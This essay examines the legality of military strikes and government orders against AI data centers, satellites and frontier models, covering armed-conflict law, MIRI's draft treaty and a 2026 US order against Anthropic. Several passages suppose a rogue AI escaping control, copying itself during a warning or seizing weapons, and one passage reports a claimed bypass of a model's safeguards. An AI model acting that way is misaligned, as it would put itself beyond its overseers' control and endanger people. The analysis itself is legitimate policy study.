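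Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* points out that a particular building has to serve the military to be a lawful target, so a contract with the armed forces is not enough. A data center that processes intelligence or runs targeting software would qualify, but one that stores park rangers' personnel records would not.

The test is harder to apply to a data center that trains AI. According to Just Security, a site that trained a military model in the past is not a lawful target unless the military is using the site now or plans to. So a data center may be civilian again by the time the model it trained alarms a rival government. Future military use counts only if the evidence would convince a reasonable commander that it will happen. A secret project to build superintelligence for the army would probably meet that standard, but a company training a general-purpose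 model that the army might buy someday would not.

A rogue AI fits the definition even less well. The test is whether an object contributes to the enemy's military action, and a rogue AI on a company's servers contributes nothing to the host country's armed forces. On a strict reading, the building could remain a civilian object however dangerous the AI was, at least until the AI took control of weapons.

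Attackers must also resolve doubts about a target before they strike it. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war tells commanders to presume that an object is civilian unless their information indicates otherwise. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspect projects, only about 30 percent of the alarms were correct, so an alarm alone would fall far short of overcoming that presumption. Iranian state television said that Iran had struck Amazon's data centers to identify their role in supporting enemy forces, but an attacker must identify that role before striking.

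Legal experts differ on those strikes mostly because they don't know who was using the buildings. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military AI quoted in Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare* (2026), thinks the buildings were very likely purely civilian, which would make the strikes unlawful. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) warns that such strikes risk being indiscriminate. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) says there would be a serious case for treating a data center as a military objective if it materially supported intelligence processing or AI-enabled targeting, but that the public record doesn't establish that these strikes were lawful.

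The Amazon sites may not have been important to the American military. American rules generally keep military data in the United States or on its bases, according to Just Security. Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* reports that Amazon's top-secret cloud also appears to be physically separate from its commercial data centers. It adds that Iran may have cared as much about the economic damage as about any military use.

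Economic damage doesn't count as a military advantage, and neither does pressure to make peace. The United States takes a broader view and considers objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports that pay for it, to be lawful targets. Just Security notes that most states and commentators reject this view, since nearly every productive business could qualify. During a war, the American view would make it easier for the United States to justify bombing Chinese data centers, and for China to justify bombing data centers in the United States, whose economy depends heavily on technology companies.

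### How much civilian harm is too much?

Even if a data center is a military objective, an attacker may not cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce any civilian harm.

Many data centers have both military and civilian customers. The United States and Israel treat a shared building as a single military objective, so the attacker doesn't have to count the destruction of civilian servers inside it as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many others think the attacker must count it. By the ICRC's standard, an attacker might have to use a cyberattack on the military's servers, or hit only part of the building, if that would achieve the same result. On either view, the attacker must count the deaths of engineers and guards in the building, because they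 are civilians.

An attacker has to weigh lost services only if they lead to physical harm. If an attack shut down a hospital's records and patients died, the attacker should have considered those deaths, provided they were foreseeable. If people in Dubai couldn't open their banking apps for a day, that would legally be an inconvenience, unless it led to something like severe hunger. Experts haven't settled whether the loss of a system's function counts as harm by itself, or whether destroyed data counts as a destroyed object.

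A strike on a large cloud provider could interrupt the work of millions of people for weeks, yet that disruption would count for almost nothing under these rules. Deaths do count, but an attacker may not be able to foresee them, because cloud companies don't publish which hospitals or water utilities depend on which building.

Backups make a strike harder to justify. Just Security observes that if military data is stored at several sites, destroying one of them offers little advantage, so less civilian harm is acceptable. The same reasoning should apply to model weights and chips. By the earlier formula, destroying one of ten equal sites would delay a developer by about five weeks if its computing power triples yearly. Killing 40 people might be acceptable for a year's delay but excessive for five weeks. An attacker could answer that the strike is part of a larger campaign, and many governments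 judge military advantage by the attack as a whole.

Attackers are also supposed to warn civilians when circumstances permit. Iran told employees of American technology companies to stay away from their workplaces before an attack it had threatened for April 1, which it had not yet carried out when Truthdig reported on the threat. A warning does little to hinder an attack meant to destroy a building, but if the aim is to stop an AI, it gives the owner time to copy the weights, or a rogue AI time to copy itself. An attacker would therefore probably claim that circumstances did not permit a warning.

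Whether a strike is lawful also depends on the target. Hendrycks and his coauthors list power plants among the targets of sabotage and kinetic strikes, and some AI companies are buying nuclear power. The law gives nuclear power stations special protection because an attack could release radiation over a large area. A plant that also supplies hospitals and water pumps can be a lawful target, but the foreseeable deaths from a blackout would weigh heavily against attacking it.

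Governments have a duty to take feasible steps to protect their own civilians from attacks, which could mean keeping military AI out of commercial data centers. South Korea's military has its own data center, so when North Korea attacked it, civilian services were unaffected. Technology firms also have reason to care about this separation. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) describes the legal risks they face in conflict zones, from becoming a target to being liable for the consequences.

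### Satellites and nuclear explosions

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit, but it doesn't ban conventional weapons there, and no treaty bans anti-satellite missiles. The UN Charter applies in space as it does on land. A satellite stays under the jurisdiction of the country that registered it, and countries are responsible for what their companies do in orbit. A foreign government that feared an AI on a Starmind satellite would therefore have to raise the matter with the US government. Destroying the satellite without American consent would need the same kind of justification as bombing American property on the ground.

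The treaty also requires states to show due regard for other countries' interests and to consult them before doing anything that might seriously interfere with their activities. An attack that scattered thousands of fragments through busy orbits would be hard to reconcile with these duties. Under a separate convention, a state must pay for damage its space objects cause in orbit if the state was at fault. The convention doesn't clearly say who pays when one country's missile breaks up another country's satellite and the pieces hit a satellite belonging to a third.

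A nuclear explosion in space would face a more direct obstacle in the 1963 test ban treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Read literally, this rules out the electromagnetic pulse that Vermeer considered, whatever its purpose. American officials have said that the treaty doesn't restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war, but a government relying on that reading would have to explain whom it was at war with. China and France never joined the treaty. A member can withdraw with three months' notice, but that would be too slow against an AI that is already spreading.

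The pulse would also damage electronics in countries that had done nothing wrong. In Europe, the pulse from a single explosion would reach several countries, and each could reasonably say that the attacker had used force against it.

### Strikes as enforcement of a treaty

Some researchers want strikes to enforce an agreement, not to act on one government's fears. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a *Time* article, Yudkowsky (2023) proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would track every GPU sold and keep lowering the limit on computing power as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

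Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence built under present conditions to kill everyone on Earth. If he is right, even a nuclear war would be the lesser evil, since some people would survive it. A strike is much harder to justify for someone who thinks the danger is small. Suppose a nuclear war would kill half of humanity, and a strike would halve the chance that the AI project kills everyone. If that chance is 50 percent without a strike, the strike saves lives on average as long as it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than 50 percentage points. If it is 1 percent, the limit is 1 point.

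Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the point more mildly in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that if a country is determined to press ahead despite international pressure, member countries may need to use military force, which they call "not ideal."

Researchers at MIRI have since drafted such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a hundredth of the imaginary trillion-weight run described earlier, and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites.

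The draft's Article XII covers "Protective Actions," which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. A member could take them against any country, whether or not it had joined, on credible evidence that the country was building superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The actions would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

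To guard against abuse, the draft requires a member that attacks to explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The member may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government, and the coalition's Executive Council reviews the attack afterward. In return, members promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows the rules. Scher and colleagues argue that other treaties leave the threat of force implicit, and that stating it makes the deterrent clearer and easier to limit.

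A strike under the draft might still be illegal. A treaty violation doesn't make a company's data center a military objective. The draft directs members to minimize civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements," while the law of armed conflict forbids excessive civilian harm even if avoiding it means the mission fails. The UN Charter also takes priority over any other treaty, so members can't give themselves a right to use force that the Charter denies.

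### Objections to treaty strikes

A treaty doesn't bind countries that never joined it. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* made this point against Yudkowsky, who would have members attack non-signatories as well as signatories. MIRI answers that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, so members would be defending themselves under Article 51. But any government can make that argument without a treaty, and it has the same weaknesses when several make it together.

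The treaty would help more by making Security Council approval for a strike easier to get. If the United States and China had both signed, neither would be likely to veto a resolution to enforce it, leaving Russia, Britain and France as the only other countries that could. The Council can impose rules on every country, as it did in 2004 when it ordered them all to keep weapons of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands. A strike with its approval would have a much stronger legal basis than one under Article XII alone.

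A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* says that authorizing such a strike would be unprecedented, and notes that countries never signed a treaty to bomb anyone suspected of having a reactor. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the 2025 strikes on Iran and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents. These cases show that governments sometimes attack weapons programs, but not that the attacks were lawful. Russia and China condemned the 1998 bombing.

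The draft also gives most of the control to the two strongest AI powers, the United States and China. They would be the first members of the Executive Council, which could admit others. Scher and colleagues say this reflects where power lies, and that a small council can act faster. Other countries would get access to monitored chips if they joined, and non-members would face an embargo. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also unequal, since it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, but nearly every country has joined it.

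Enforcement would probably be selective, whatever the treaty's terms. Yudkowsky wants no exceptions, and his willingness to risk a nuclear exchange implies that members should be ready to strike even a nuclear power. But a threat to bomb a data center in the Gulf is much more believable than a threat to bomb one in China. Smaller countries would know this when deciding whether to sign.

The draft also makes it easier to attack a site than to inspect it. A surprise inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data center. A Protective Action needs no prior vote, so a member could attack a site that the council had just refused to inspect, as long as the member thought its evidence was credible. If the council also needs consensus to find a violation, an attacker with a seat on the council could block a finding against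 itself. Requiring a vote before a strike would fix this, but it would also let the United States or China block a strike on its own project.

Countries would find it very hard to leave the treaty. A withdrawing member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked afterward. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb. Scher and colleagues admit that their terms go beyond the precedents they could find. Strict terms would make the treaty harder to break, but they might stop countries from joining.

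Barnett and Scher nevertheless list international legitimacy as an advantage of a coordinated halt. In their judgment, a halt carries a low risk of war and a world of mutual sabotage a high one. These ratings seem reasonable if nearly every country joins. If several large countries stay out, the members would have to attack them or let the halt fail. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

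### Who decides that an AI is dangerous enough?

Under a treaty like MIRI's, a training run over the limit would be a violation whether or not anyone could prove that the resulting model was dangerous. Like any early red line, the limit would also prohibit some harmless projects. Training DeepSeek's R1, released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the limit.

Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the limit would achieve what once took 81 times as much computing. They propose restricting research to prevent this, but inspectors would then have to detect prohibited research too, and governments could disagree about it.

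Without a treaty, the attacker would decide for itself whether its evidence justified a strike. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented intelligence to the Security Council that he said showed Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. The United States invaded the next month, and inspectors never found the stockpiles. A government with evidence about a rival's AI would be asking people to trust similar sources, and outsiders would find the evidence harder to judge than the photographs of trucks Powell showed. Publishing it might also expose a spy or reveal the research.

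The attacker could show the evidence privately to experts from a few countries that had no stake in the race. A government that had assembled this group beforehand could still consult it in an emergency, when there might be time only for a phone call. If even friendly experts weren't persuaded, that would be a good reason not to strike.

The attacker owes uninvolved countries at least a warning if the strike could affect them, and compensation if it does. Their citizens may have data in the targeted building or depend on a satellite near the target. Even rivals can compensate each other for mistakes. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the victims and their families. But Israel paid Iraq nothing for bombing the Osirak reactor.

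### Who can give the order at home?

In the United States, the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Presidents of both parties have ordered limited strikes without asking Congress. Justice Department lawyers have defended such strikes when they served an important national interest and the expected fighting was too limited to amount to a war. A strike on a data center in a small country might meet both conditions, but a strike in China would be much harder to defend because the lawyers also consider the risk of escalation.

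The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and generally to end the hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. Neither deadline does much to restrain a one-night raid. For covert sabotage, the president has to sign a written finding and inform the intelligence committees, or in exceptional cases only eight congressional leaders. The most drastic option, setting off nuclear weapons in space, is subject to the fewest checks, because the president could order it without anyone's approval.

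Other democracies have different rules on who can authorize a strike. Germany's government needs parliament's consent to send armed forces into combat abroad. A British prime minister can legally order a strike without a vote, though governments have often held one since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A vote would slow the response to a rogue AI, but it would also give legislators a chance to question the intelligence reports before a strike on a nuclear power.

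A government can try ordering a company within its borders to switch off its model. The United States came close to this on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

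The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it usable as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow flaw that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other companies' models could also find. Just Security's analysis of the order found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic.

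The legal basis was also doubtful. The government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein thinks the controls could plausibly cover the model's weights, but the weights never left Anthropic's servers, and it is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to close a similar gap. An essay from the Harvard Law Review considers whether the government could have used another authority, such as sanctions law. An expert quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* said export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products."

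The order also cut off people who might have helped, including cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On June 26, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 with restricted access. It then lifted the order, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a private company's model.

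The government's rules are still uncertain. An executive order from the same month had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, but R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the Anthropic order imposed it anyway, with even less process. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) points out that in October the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

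The episode is encouraging about how quickly a dangerous AI could be shut down. One letter took two of the world's most capable models out of public use by the next day, whereas Colgan and colleagues doubted that officials could lawfully cut the power in time. But the letter worked because Anthropic obeyed and still controlled the models. The letter ended customers' access but left the weights intact. A company that had lost control of its AI could have been unable to comply with the same letter.

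Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for such orders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something similar days before the letter came. His proposal would let the government block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favoritism. A law like that would make the facts harder to dispute, but it would mainly govern a model's release. If an AI had already escaped, officials would also need authority over the data centers, network companies and utilities that kept it running.
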